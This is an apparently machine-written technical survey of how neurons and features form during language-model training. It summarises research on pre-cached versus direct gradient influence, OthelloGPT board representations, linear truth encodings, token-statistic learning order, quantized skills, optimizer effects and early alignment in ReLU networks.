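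Adam's running average of the gradient, m, splits exactly into the three components, but its running average of the squared gradient, s, doesn't, because squaring a sum creates cross terms. Rofin and colleagues therefore keep a separate m for each component and divide all three by the same √s, computed from the full gradient. The three steps add up to Adam's actual step, but the size of each component's step still depends on the others, because all of them affect s.

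In Majority, the shared component had most of the influence on the most-frequent-token feature during the random half, until the tenth token, where the feature first helps predict the next token. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached component produced the mark for "A" in the untied models, but the ordinary models showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary models learned a less robust shortcut.

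### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never receives the board, yet earlier researchers could read much of the board from its residual stream. Other researchers found this internal representation unreliable, especially when different boards allowed the same next moves.

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as useful at a given move if changing the colour of its piece would change which moves were legal. Their 95% confidence intervals for the integrated influence were:

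| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct component helped the model represent useful squares but had no detectable effect on useless ones. This could explain why probes read the useless squares less accurately, and why the gap grew with depth. The model still represented the useless squares, mainly because of sharing. The interval for the shared component has a midpoint of 6.4, compared with 1.8 for the pre-cached component. A piece that doesn't affect the legal moves now may determine them later in the game, and the same weights process both positions.

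The results come from a single training run, cover the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and vary a lot between positions. A myopic version of the model trained less stably, predicted moves less well and represented the board much more weakly.

### Syntax and position in a story

For natural language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token extracts from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. They probed for the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical relations, and each token's position in the original story.

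Probes for the syntactic features did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, direct influence on these features exceeded pre-cached influence in every layer. This makes sense, since a word's part of speech restricts what can follow it. For position in the story, however, pre-cached influence exceeded direct influence in the two middle layers, and it began only after a noticeable transition during training.

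In Rofin and colleagues' experiment, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, far more than the 0.12 increase Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups block the gradient. An attention head uses its key and value weights to extract information from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues let later losses train these weights and block the gradient only below them. According to their description, Rofin and colleagues block it after the keys and values, so these weights can learn only from a head's attention to its own position. Their myopic models may therefore have trouble both using earlier positions and preparing for later ones. The models, data and length of training also differ.

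### Estimates from a finished model

Retraining a large model twice takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They took features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at layer 15. For each feature, they found texts that activate it strongly, removed the feature where it was most active, and measured how the model's predictions changed. Q is the total change in later predictions divided by the change in the next one. Under certain assumptions, including that the model fits its data perfectly, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence.

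Among the 14,565 features with a measurable effect, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. The highest-scoring feature responds to class and method definitions in code. A feature for the article "An" had a low Q of 0.011, as expected for a feature that mainly restricts the next word. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes, although language models wrote the feature descriptions and sorted the features. Adding high-Q features to the stream during generation produced more code and punctuation.

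Q describes only the finished model and small changes to it. If a feature formed because it helped predict the next token, and later layers then came to use it for something else, its Q could be high even though pre-caching played no part in forming it. Q also leaves out sharing, the largest influence on the useless squares in Othello.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens several positions ahead from Gemma's residual stream. High-Q features contributed less to these maps than low-Q features, which again supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. How far ahead a model's information extends may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models carry information about only the next few tokens in a grammar task, but about more distant tokens in a path-finding task.

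A feature for a later word can also help predict the next one, so the direct gradient could build it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and finds features for a planned word, such as "accountant", that make the model write "an" instead of "a". Larger models were better at planning in this way.

### From directions to single neurons

The features in these experiments are directions in the residual stream. Many neurons and attention heads can write along the same direction, so the influence on a direction doesn't identify which of them changed.

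The same split works for one MLP neuron. Let g_{t,j} be the error signal that the loss at position j sends to the neuron's output at position t. Over a whole text, the gradient for its read vector is

Σ_t Σ_{j≥t} φ′(z_t)(w·g_{t,j})x_t

For a chosen position i, the term with t = j = i is the direct part, the terms with t = i and j > i are the pre-cached part, and all terms with t ≠ i are shared. A stop-gradient on the neuron's activation at position i separates these parts. Splitting the gradient for the write vector as well would require a stop-gradient on the neuron's output, a·w, instead. Neurons in the last layer get no pre-cached signal, because no attention head takes their output as input.

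Rofin and colleagues did not test single neurons. For one, the influence measure would compare the neuron's activation with its final value, so it wouldn't need a probe, but it would still need two runs. For a ReLU neuron, it would be better to compare z, the input to the activation function. While such a neuron is inactive, small changes to its weights don't change its activation, so the measure would miss any progress towards firing.

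### True and false statements

A linear classifier on a language model's residual stream can often separate true statements from false ones. Truth is another feature that may help more with predicting later tokens than the next one. In "The capital city of France is Rome", the error only appears at "Rome", and a full stop is likely to follow whether the city is right or wrong.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, recognising a false statement helps predict the next claim. The researchers looked for such clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a set of news articles with labels for whether each event happened. The probability that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" was 0.0009, about twice the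 0.00044 expected by chance. This supports the hypothesis only loosely, because the label also applies when an article correctly reports that something did not happen.

The paper's toy data define the incentive precisely. Each sequence has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects such as countries and y and y′ are attributes such as capitals. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from A possible attributes. "Correct" here means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in training.

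Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction gives the correct y′ a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest evenly. Its loss is then about −log ρ on true sequences and log A − log(1 − ρ) on false ones. If it uses the first pair, it can be certain of y′ after a true pair and spread its prediction evenly after a false one, with losses of 0 and log A. When A is large, the average saving approaches

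H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This benefit is 0.69 at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.056 at ρ = 0.99. It occurs where the model has read x′ and must predict y′, so the direct gradient can build a truth feature there. One position earlier, at y, the next token is a random subject, so a truth feature at y could only come from pre-caching or sharing.

### How the toy model separates them

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a model with one attention layer and no MLP, and therefore no neurons in the sense used here. The attention layer averages over all positions so far, after multiplying each input by a learned matrix W. Write e for a token's input vector and u for its unembedding row, c(x) for the correct attribute of subject x, and s(y) for the subject to which attribute y belongs. In simplified form, training produces

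W e_x = β u_{c(x)} − α e_x

W e_y = α e_{s(y)} − β u_y

where α and β are positive. If y is the correct attribute of x, the two results cancel. If it isn't, four perpendicular vectors remain, and the stream is longer. The final normalisation divides the stream by its length, so everything else in it becomes smaller after a false pair.

For example, let α = β = 1 and ignore what W does to the position vectors. At x′, the stream also contains a vector of length 1 that marks the third position. Normalisation scales this component to 0.80 after a true pair and 0.71 after a false one, so a linear classifier can separate the two cases. The score of the correct y′ falls from 0.27 to 0.24 and ties with the score of c(x), the correct answer for the first subject, so the prediction becomes less certain.

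Normalisation also helps create this structure during training. Early updates make W map each subject to its correct attribute, so the vector being normalised contains both e_x and u_{c(x)}. The gradient is perpendicular to this vector, so it excludes the part of a push towards u_{c(x)} that would only lengthen the vector. The remaining part points towards u_{c(x)} and away from e_x. In a simplified version of the model, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce both equations.

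They then trained the embeddings and attention weights as well, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the attributes and predicted the correct y′ with near certainty, even after a false first pair. A linear truth encoding appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, and it did so quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute on false sequences. This order is plausible because the model can't tell whether y is wrong until it has learned the correct answer, and only 1% of the sequences are false.

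The encoding took longer to appear as ρ increased. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not when every sequence was true. With three layers, four of five runs first encoded truth at y, where it didn't help predict the next token, and then copied it to x′. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't split the gradient, so they can't say how much of this came from pre-caching and how much from sharing.

### Checks on natural language

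Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. Small transformers with MLP layers went through the same two phases. This confirms that the incentive works on natural sentences, but the researchers created the clustering themselves by pairing the statements this way.

They also tested Llama 3 8B, which they had not trained. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Moving the residual stream at layer 11 from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones made the correct answer more likely again. The model therefore behaves as the hypothesis predicts, but these results don't show which training signal produced the direction.

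The checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B show training more directly. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each checkpoint groups of four statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after a false context than after a true one, and how well a linear probe could tell the two contexts apart. A probe score of 0.5 is chance.

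| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false context | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

As in the toy model, uncertainty after a false context continued to grow after memorisation had slowed. But all three measures were rising together by step 3,000, so the phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that they overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation separates true from false in Pythia, where the separation builds gradually over many layers. The results fit the proposed incentive better than the toy model's mechanism, and they do not show whether particular MLP neurons help to compute the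 feature.

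## Which regularities in text leave a lasting mark, and in what order

A Pythia run makes 143,000 updates, and each one averages the gradients of about two million tokens. One token may push a neuron's write vector towards "und" and another may push it away again, and over a long stretch of text most of these pushes cancel. The neuron's lasting changes come from pushes in a direction that the tokens have in common.

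### The average push on a write vector

For a last-layer neuron, one token's gradient for the write vector is a·g, with g = Uᵀ(p − e_y). Averaged over the training text, gradient descent therefore changes the write vector by

η Uᵀ E[a(e_y − p)]

where E is the average over all positions. This expression becomes simpler early in training, when the model has learned how common each token is but can't yet tell contexts apart. Its prediction p is then the same everywhere and equals π, the list of overall token frequencies. The average of e_y is also π, since e_y just records which token came next. So

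E[a(e_y − π)] = E[a e_y] − E[a]π = Cov(a, e_y)

The average push on the write vector is η Uᵀ Cov(a, e_y). For a single token v, the covariance equals π_v times the difference between the neuron's average activation just before v and its overall average. The write vector therefore moves towards the rows of U for tokens that tend to follow when the neuron is more active than usual, and away from the rows for those that tend to follow when it is less active.

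Suppose 1% of the text is German, and a neuron happens to have an average activation of 0.55 on German and 0.50 on everything else. Suppose also that within each language its activation has nothing to do with the next token. The covariance for token v is then

0.01 × 0.99 × (0.55 − 0.50) × (frequency of v in German − frequency of v elsewhere)

If "und" makes up 3% of German tokens, "the" makes up 4% of the other text, and neither occurs in the other set, the covariance is about +0.000015 for "und" and −0.000020 for "the". The neuron barely distinguishes the languages, yet the average update already makes it raise "und" and lower "the". The update for a German word a thousand times rarer than "und" is a thousand times smaller, so the neuron learns the common words first.

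A similar calculation shows that if the neuron is active everywhere with slope 1, the average update to the read vector is η Cov(x, s_y), where s_v = u_v·w is the score the write vector gives token v. The read vector moves towards inputs that tend to precede tokens the write vector already scores highly. Each vector's small bias towards German therefore strengthens the other's.

Later in training, p varies with context, and the full expression E[a(e_y − p)] applies. It shrinks to zero once the neuron's activation no longer correlates with the model's remaining errors. If other neurons and attention heads learn to predict German words after German text, German text stops changing this neuron, however selective for German it is. A regularity therefore changes a neuron only while the rest of the model fails to predict it. Because of weight decay, the change lasts only if some of that error remains.

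### How common a pattern has to be

The covariance is an average over all text, and a real batch only estimates it. Let f be the share of tokens that show some pattern and N the number of tokens in a batch. Along a chosen direction in the neuron's weights, let c be the average push from each occurrence and σ the standard deviation of the push from any single token. The batch average then contains a signal of fc and noise of σ/√N, so

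signal-to-noise ratio = (c/σ) f √N

Over T steps, the signal grows in proportion to T and the noise only in proportion to √T. The table uses Pythia's batch of 2,097,152 tokens and assumes c = σ.

| Pattern occurs in | Occurrences per batch | Ratio after one step | Steps until signal equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tokens | 2,097 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 210 | 0.145 | 48 |
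| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 21 | 0.0145 | 4,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 tokens | 2 | 0.00145 | 477,000 |

The signal from a pattern found in 1 of 10,000 tokens is almost undetectable in a single update but clear after a few hundred. For a pattern found in 1 of a million tokens, the noise would still be larger than the signal at the end of Pythia's training run.

These figures are rough because tokens from the same document resemble each other, so a batch contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, and because the weights that produce the pushes keep changing. The noise also depends on how often the neuron fires. If a neuron is silent on 99% of unrelated text, σ falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, and the single-step ratio for the 1-in-10,000 pattern rises to 1.45. Neurons that are already somewhat selective can therefore learn rare patterns much faster than neurons that fire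 on everything.

### Word statistics in the earliest weights

Covariances like these can describe whole weight matrices. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived what gradient descent does to a transformer with attention layers but no MLP layers, starting from zero or very small random weights. They found that the early weights are close to combinations of three statistics of the training text:

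| Statistic | What it records | Example from children's stories | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | How often one word directly follows another | "truck" after "red" | Output weights |
| Context | How often one word occurs anywhere before another | "pond" before "fish" | Value weights, together with bigrams |
| Interchangeability | How far two words follow the same words | "happy" and "sad" | Attention weights, together with context |

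The bigram entry for words i and j is P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The formula for the write vector gives the same result for an imaginary neuron with activation 1 on word i and 0 on all others. The entry differs from the covariance only because Im and colleagues start from a model that gives every word the same probability, so they subtract P(i)/V instead of P(i)P(j).

The matrices also grow at different rates. After s steps, the output weights are proportional to s, the value weights roughly to s² and the attention weights roughly to s⁴. The value and attention weights start slowly because their gradients pass through the matrices that grow before them, which are still close to zero. The model therefore learns what follows each word before it learns which earlier words to attend to.

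Im and colleagues checked the theory on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data, by which point the loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35. This is much better than their theorem guarantees, since its informal version covers only about five steps with these settings.

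Im and colleagues also compared the statistics with Pythia 1.4B, which does have MLP layers, at checkpoints up to step 512. Its token representations initially matched the predicted structure closely in all layers, then moved away from it, starting with the lower layers. Leaving out a layer's MLP output made little difference except in the first layer. They suggest that early MLP layers may function much like the value weights. But they compared correlations between whole sets of token representations, so the result doesn't establish that any single neuron follows these statistics.

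### Similar words without repeated contexts

Bigrams recur constantly, but a context of fifty tokens almost always appears only once in the training data, followed by a single next token, so no two long contexts share a distribution of next tokens that could mark them as similar. *Beyond Co-occurence* points out that neural collapse, a known result for balanced classification, predicts that training will then push all representations equally far apart. Language models nevertheless represent "red" as closer to "blue" than to "circle".

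The paper sets up a task in which the inputs share hidden attributes but each has its own label. Early in training, the representations cluster by shared attribute even though the labels give no reason to group them. With enough capacity and time, the clusters disappear and the representations become equally spaced, as neural collapse predicts.

The update formula may explain the early clusters. An update on input x changes a neuron's response to x′ in proportion to x·x′, so its responses to inputs that share parts change together until the model learns to separate them. A language model that reads most of its text only once may never reach the later stage. Both points are inferences, and the experiment used a controlled task rather than natural text.

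### Simple statistics come first

If the model starts by giving every token the same probability, the average push on a write vector has an extra term:

Uᵀ E[a(e_y − 1/V)] = Uᵀ (Cov(a, e_y) + E[a](π − 1/V))

The extra term moves the write vector of every neuron with a positive average activation towards common tokens, regardless of what activates the neuron. In the German example, the extra term for "the" is about 0.02, a thousand times larger than the covariance. Overall token frequencies should therefore dominate the first updates, and differences between contexts should emerge only once the predictions match those frequencies.

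Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, observed this order in Pythia. They counted single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile and used the counts to generate artificial text. In the unigram text, each token is drawn at random according to its overall frequency. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that has learned only token frequencies would predict the unigram text as well as any model could.

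Across the suite, the loss reached its first low point on unigram text before it did on bigram text, in both cases between steps 64 and 256 (roughly 130 to 540 million tokens). Both losses then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacks. This rise overlaps with the reorganisation of Pythia's unembedding that He and colleagues dated to steps 512 to 1,600.

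After that, the losses fell again. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to pick up the statistics of the artificial text while reading it. Pythia 12B's loss on bigram text began to fall over the course of a sequence only after training step 8,000, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. In some smaller models, the losses rose again late in training, possibly because the models lost some of these simple statistics as they learned more complex ones.

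The order hardly changed across random seeds, with up to ten runs per model size. A much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, didn't consistently change the shape of the curves either. But Belrose and colleagues measured only predictions, and a model can predict bigrams well without having a neuron devoted to any particular pair of tokens.

### Frequency and sudden learning

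In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea of a learning order from token statistics to everything a model learns. They proposed that a model's abilities consist of separate pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A model has either learned a quantum or not. Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share p_k of tokens, and p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1). Once a model has learned the first n quanta, its loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^−α. A smooth overall loss curve can therefore be the sum of many sudden improvements.

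"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. A pattern a hundred times rarer would take a hundred times as long. The growth of a single neuron gives this assumption some support. In the simplified case described earlier, a neuron's two vectors took about 460 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1. If the pattern occurs at only one position in a hundred, they take about 46,000. Most of the growth comes in the second half of that time, so the neuron would seem to learn suddenly. However, where noise from other text is the main obstacle, the signal-to-noise estimate gives a time proportional to 1/f², so rare patterns would take much longer to learn.

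Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to compute, for each subtask, whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

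The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They can explain this by assuming that several quanta contribute to each prediction, but they acknowledge that gradual learning might be the simpler explanation.

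### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a language model by grouping tokens that would change the model's weights in similar ways. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model in their experiments predicted with a loss below 0.1. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights, scaled it to length 1, and compared the angles between gradients. They then used a standard clustering method to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

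For one neuron's write vector, the dot product of two tokens' gradients is a₁a₂(g₁·g₂). It is large and positive when both tokens activate the neuron and have similar error signals, so their updates reinforce each other. The full comparison is the sum of such products over all the model's weights.

Many of the groups made sense. One, for example, contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Most groups contained a single repeated token, usually predictable for the same reason each time. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08 from Pythia's scaling curve. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is only weak support for the theory.

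The method is also limited as evidence of how a neuron formed, because it uses gradients from a finished model on tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. Those tokens may push the weights in similar directions now even if they didn't when the model was learning the behaviour. Michaud and colleagues call the method neither very principled nor scalable. They also think the riskiest part of their theory is probably the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete.

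### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency alone can't explain the order if one skill makes another easier to learn. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model had to memorise the correct attributes before it could detect false ones. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds such dependencies to the quantization model. In this version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need it (its demand) and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the model can already do (its conditional complexity). The paper's example is the function x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but easier for a network that can already square a number.

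The derivation uses the same kind of sum that determines a neuron's average push. A small gradient step lowers the loss on one example by about η times the dot product of that example's gradient with the average gradient. If many examples need the same missing skill, their gradients share a direction, and the average gradient has a larger component in that direction. Conditional complexity covers how far the weights have to move in that direction and how strongly each example pushes them.

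Minniti and colleagues first trained networks on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty but different frequency. The networks usually learned the more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. They then built pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task depended on the answer to its "parent". When the child occurred 1.1 times as often as the parent, the networks learned the parent first. When it occurred five times as often, they learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent. Networks can therefore learn the same two functions in either order, depending on how often each appears in the training data.

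In their least artificial test, a small transformer learned to turn digits into English number names. They extracted 13 candidate quanta from its checkpoints. In a separate, finer breakdown into 22 quanta, those learned later tended to be less frequent, as the theory predicts. They measured complexity by counting roughly how many groups of MLP weights each quantum changed, which they call only a simple proxy. They haven't tested the theory on natural language or on large language models, where skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned parts.

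### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

Some neurons seem to specialise in rare tokens, which is surprising given how little signal rare patterns get. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for such neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models. They ablated one neuron at a time and measured how much the loss changed on rare tokens, which they defined as correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary.

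In a ranking of neurons by effect, the middle followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The top neurons, 1.7% of the layer in Pythia 410M, had effects above this line. The excess was close to zero at early checkpoints and grew throughout training. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) repeated the ranking with a stricter definition of rare tokens and also found neurons above the line, about 1% of the total. Common tokens showed no such excess.

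The ablations show that predictions of rare tokens depend on these neurons in the finished model, but not that rare tokens caused the neurons to form. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons that shift token scores according to frequency. Common tokens alone could train such a neuron to raise their scores when one of them is likely, and this would still change the probability of every rare token. The measure also uses the absolute change in loss, so a neuron can rank highly because it makes rare tokens harder to predict. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change how often certain tokens occur during training and see whether the same neurons develop.

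The evidence that these neurons work as a group is weaker. *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between their activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But cosine similarity can be high because two neurons both have positive average activations. The correlations in the paper's appendix, which remove those averages, are only 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large they are lower than for random neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons don't form separate clusters within the layer, although these neurons had a higher clustering score than random neurons in all five models. The difference was statistically significant in only one.

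### How the optimiser changes the order

The calculations so far assume plain gradient descent, in which a pattern ten times as common moves the weights ten times as fast. Adam instead divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, including noise. If the signal is much larger than the noise, the weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, however strong the signal is. If the noise is much larger, the average movement per step is roughly η times the signal-to-noise ratio.

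Under the earlier table's assumptions, and if each pattern acts on its own weight, a pattern found in 1 of 100 tokens would move its weight only 1.2 times as fast as one found in 1 of 1,000. A pattern found in 1 of 10,000 tokens would still move its weight about ten times as fast as one found in 1 of 100,000. Adam therefore reduces the advantage of very common patterns over fairly common ones, but does little to help rare patterns overcome noise.

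Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the averaged gradient matrix into perpendicular components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and sets all the strengths to 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version of Muon with gradient descent in a two-layer linear network, where the relation between inputs and correct outputs also splits into components. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns these components one after another, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. Simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the time is proportional to √s and the weaker components finish first.

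With Muon, a neuron's update depends on the other neurons in its layer as well as on its own activation and error signal. The read vectors of all the neurons in an MLP layer form one matrix, and Muon rescales the components of that matrix's update, which mixes information from the whole layer. It also enlarges weak components that are mostly noise.

Dragutinović and colleagues argue that learning in sequence can help a network find shared structure. In one task, a network had to apply the same simple mapping between seven input formats and seven output formats, but trained on only two output formats per input format. Gradient descent found the common mapping and got the unseen combinations right. Simplified Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the others. In image experiments where a single bright pixel also indicated the answer, a network trained with Muon began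 to rely on the pixel earlier. Which optimiser did better depended on the pixel's brightness.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge Muon more favourably in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained language models with 124 million and 354 million weights on web text. The Muon models performed better than the Adam models on corrupted text and adapted better to new tasks, and their hidden states spread information over more directions. The two papers are compatible because Dragutinović and colleagues mostly compare Muon with gradient descent on small tasks, while Ruan and colleagues compare it with Adam on language. Ruan and colleagues left gradient descent out of the language experiments because it doesn't train such models effectively.

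Neither paper tracks when individual neurons in a language model become selective. Pythia's training used Adam, so the order seen in its checkpoints may not hold for models trained with Muon, such as DeepSeek-V4.

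## Why one neuron takes up a pattern and its neighbours do not

How common and useful a pattern is helps determine when a model learns it, but not which neuron learns it. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so nothing in the architecture or the training text favours one position in the layer over another. Two neurons that started with identical weights would get identical gradients at every step and stay identical throughout training.

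Random initial weights give each neuron a slightly different response to every pattern. In a stream with 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random read vector and any given direction is typically about 0.04 in size. Among the 3,072 neurons of one layer, about nine will have a cosine above 0.1, and the highest will be near 0.13. The write vectors differ by similar amounts. Training turns these small differences into a neuron that detects German and a neighbour that doesn't.

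### Two neurons that share one error

Suppose two neurons respond to the same pattern, and both write in a direction that helps. There is no activation threshold yet, so the neurons are linear. Let q be a neuron's strength, meaning the size of both its read weight and its write weight for this pattern. It contributes q² to the output, because the output depends on the product of the two. The correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Since the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, every training step changes both neurons by the same rule:

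q ← q(1 + ηe), with e = 1 − q₁² − q₂²

The neurons start with strengths of 0.02 and 0.01, and the learning rate η is 0.01.

| Step | Contribution of neuron 1 | Contribution of neuron 2 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 99.95% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.5% | 97% |
| 400 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 600 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| End | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each step multiplies both strengths by the same number, so neuron 1 always stays twice as strong as neuron 2 and contributes four times as much. They finish at 0.894 and 0.447. The gap between them has grown from 0.01 to 0.45, but neuron 2 still makes a fifth of the total contribution, and it stops growing only because no error remains. A head start alone therefore isn't enough to make one neuron solely responsible for a pattern.

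A difference in growth rate matters much more. If two neurons start equally strong but one grows at half the rate, the slower one will have grown tenfold by the time the faster one has grown a hundredfold. It then contributes only 1% as much. The activation threshold can create such differences because it determines which texts train a neuron.

### What the activation threshold adds

Now let each training step include one example of pattern A, where the output should be 1, and one of pattern B, where it should be −1. The two inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. Four ReLU neurons, without biases, start with these weights:

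| Neuron | Read weight for A | Read weight for B | Write weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Silent on B after about 30 steps, then grows on A |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Silent on B after about 65 steps, then grows on A |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 | Silent on A after about 65 steps, then grows on B |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Silent on both after about 80 steps |

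Neuron 2 initially responds more strongly to B than to A, but it ends up responding to A. Its write weight is positive, which is the wrong sign for B, so training lowers its response to B until it stops firing there, just as the neuron in the German and English example stopped firing on English. Neuron 4 loses its response to B in the same way. Because it never fired on A, it now fires on neither, and training no longer changes it.

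A single linear neuron could handle both patterns. Its response to B would fall below zero, and multiplying that response by a positive write weight would give the negative output that B requires. The threshold prevents negative responses, so the neuron has to specialise.

More than one neuron can still take up the same pattern. Neurons 1 and 2 both take up A, and from then on they share its error as in the linear example. Other patterns can separate them. If neuron 2 is still small when A's error is nearly gone, and it also responds to a pattern that the model still predicts badly, it can turn towards that pattern. When there are more patterns than neurons, some neurons may have to represent several, as in superposition.

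### Early alignment

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, showed that something similar happens in any network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons if the initial weights and the learning rate are small enough. The read vectors first turn towards a limited set of directions while the loss hardly changes. Then the neurons grow and the loss falls.

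While all the weights are tiny, a neuron's read vector can settle in only a finite number of directions, which depend on the training data and not on the number of neurons. The network's output is close to zero at this stage, so the errors are nearly constant. At any moment, the neuron is active on some training examples and inactive on the rest. Adding up the active examples' inputs, each weighted by its error, gives one direction. The read vector turns towards this direction or away from it, depending on the sign of the neuron's write weight. As it turns, the neuron may become active or inactive on some examples, which changes the sum. The vector settles when it points directly towards or away from the sum for the examples on which the neuron is then active.

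Each direction also has its own growth rate, which is higher when the sum of the errors behind it is larger. Neurons that settle on a direction with a high rate begin to affect the output earlier.

Maennel and colleagues trained a 200-neuron network to fit five points arranged in a zigzag. It had enough neurons to draw a very complicated curve, but it usually joined the points with straight lines. With larger initial weights, the same network drew a more irregular curve, and the pieces looked straight only when the researchers scaled those weights down to a tenth or less.

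In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) turned this largely heuristic argument into a proof for initial weights of a definite small size. The alignment phase lasts for a time proportional to log(1/λ), where λ is the scale of the initial weights. The proof relies on the fact that, for each neuron, the square of the write weight minus the squared length of the read vector stays constant during training. If the write weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the read vector, it can't pass through zero, so its sign never changes. The four neurons in the table meet this condition, which is why the sign of the write weight determines so much about them.

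Boursier and Flammarion call alignment "two-edged" in their title because it has a drawback as well as a benefit. It leaves the neurons pointing in a few distinct directions, which keeps the function the network learns simple, but it can also leave no neuron pointing in a direction the network will need later. They construct a small dataset on which this happens, and gradient descent then gets stuck above the lowest possible loss, even with infinitely many neurons.

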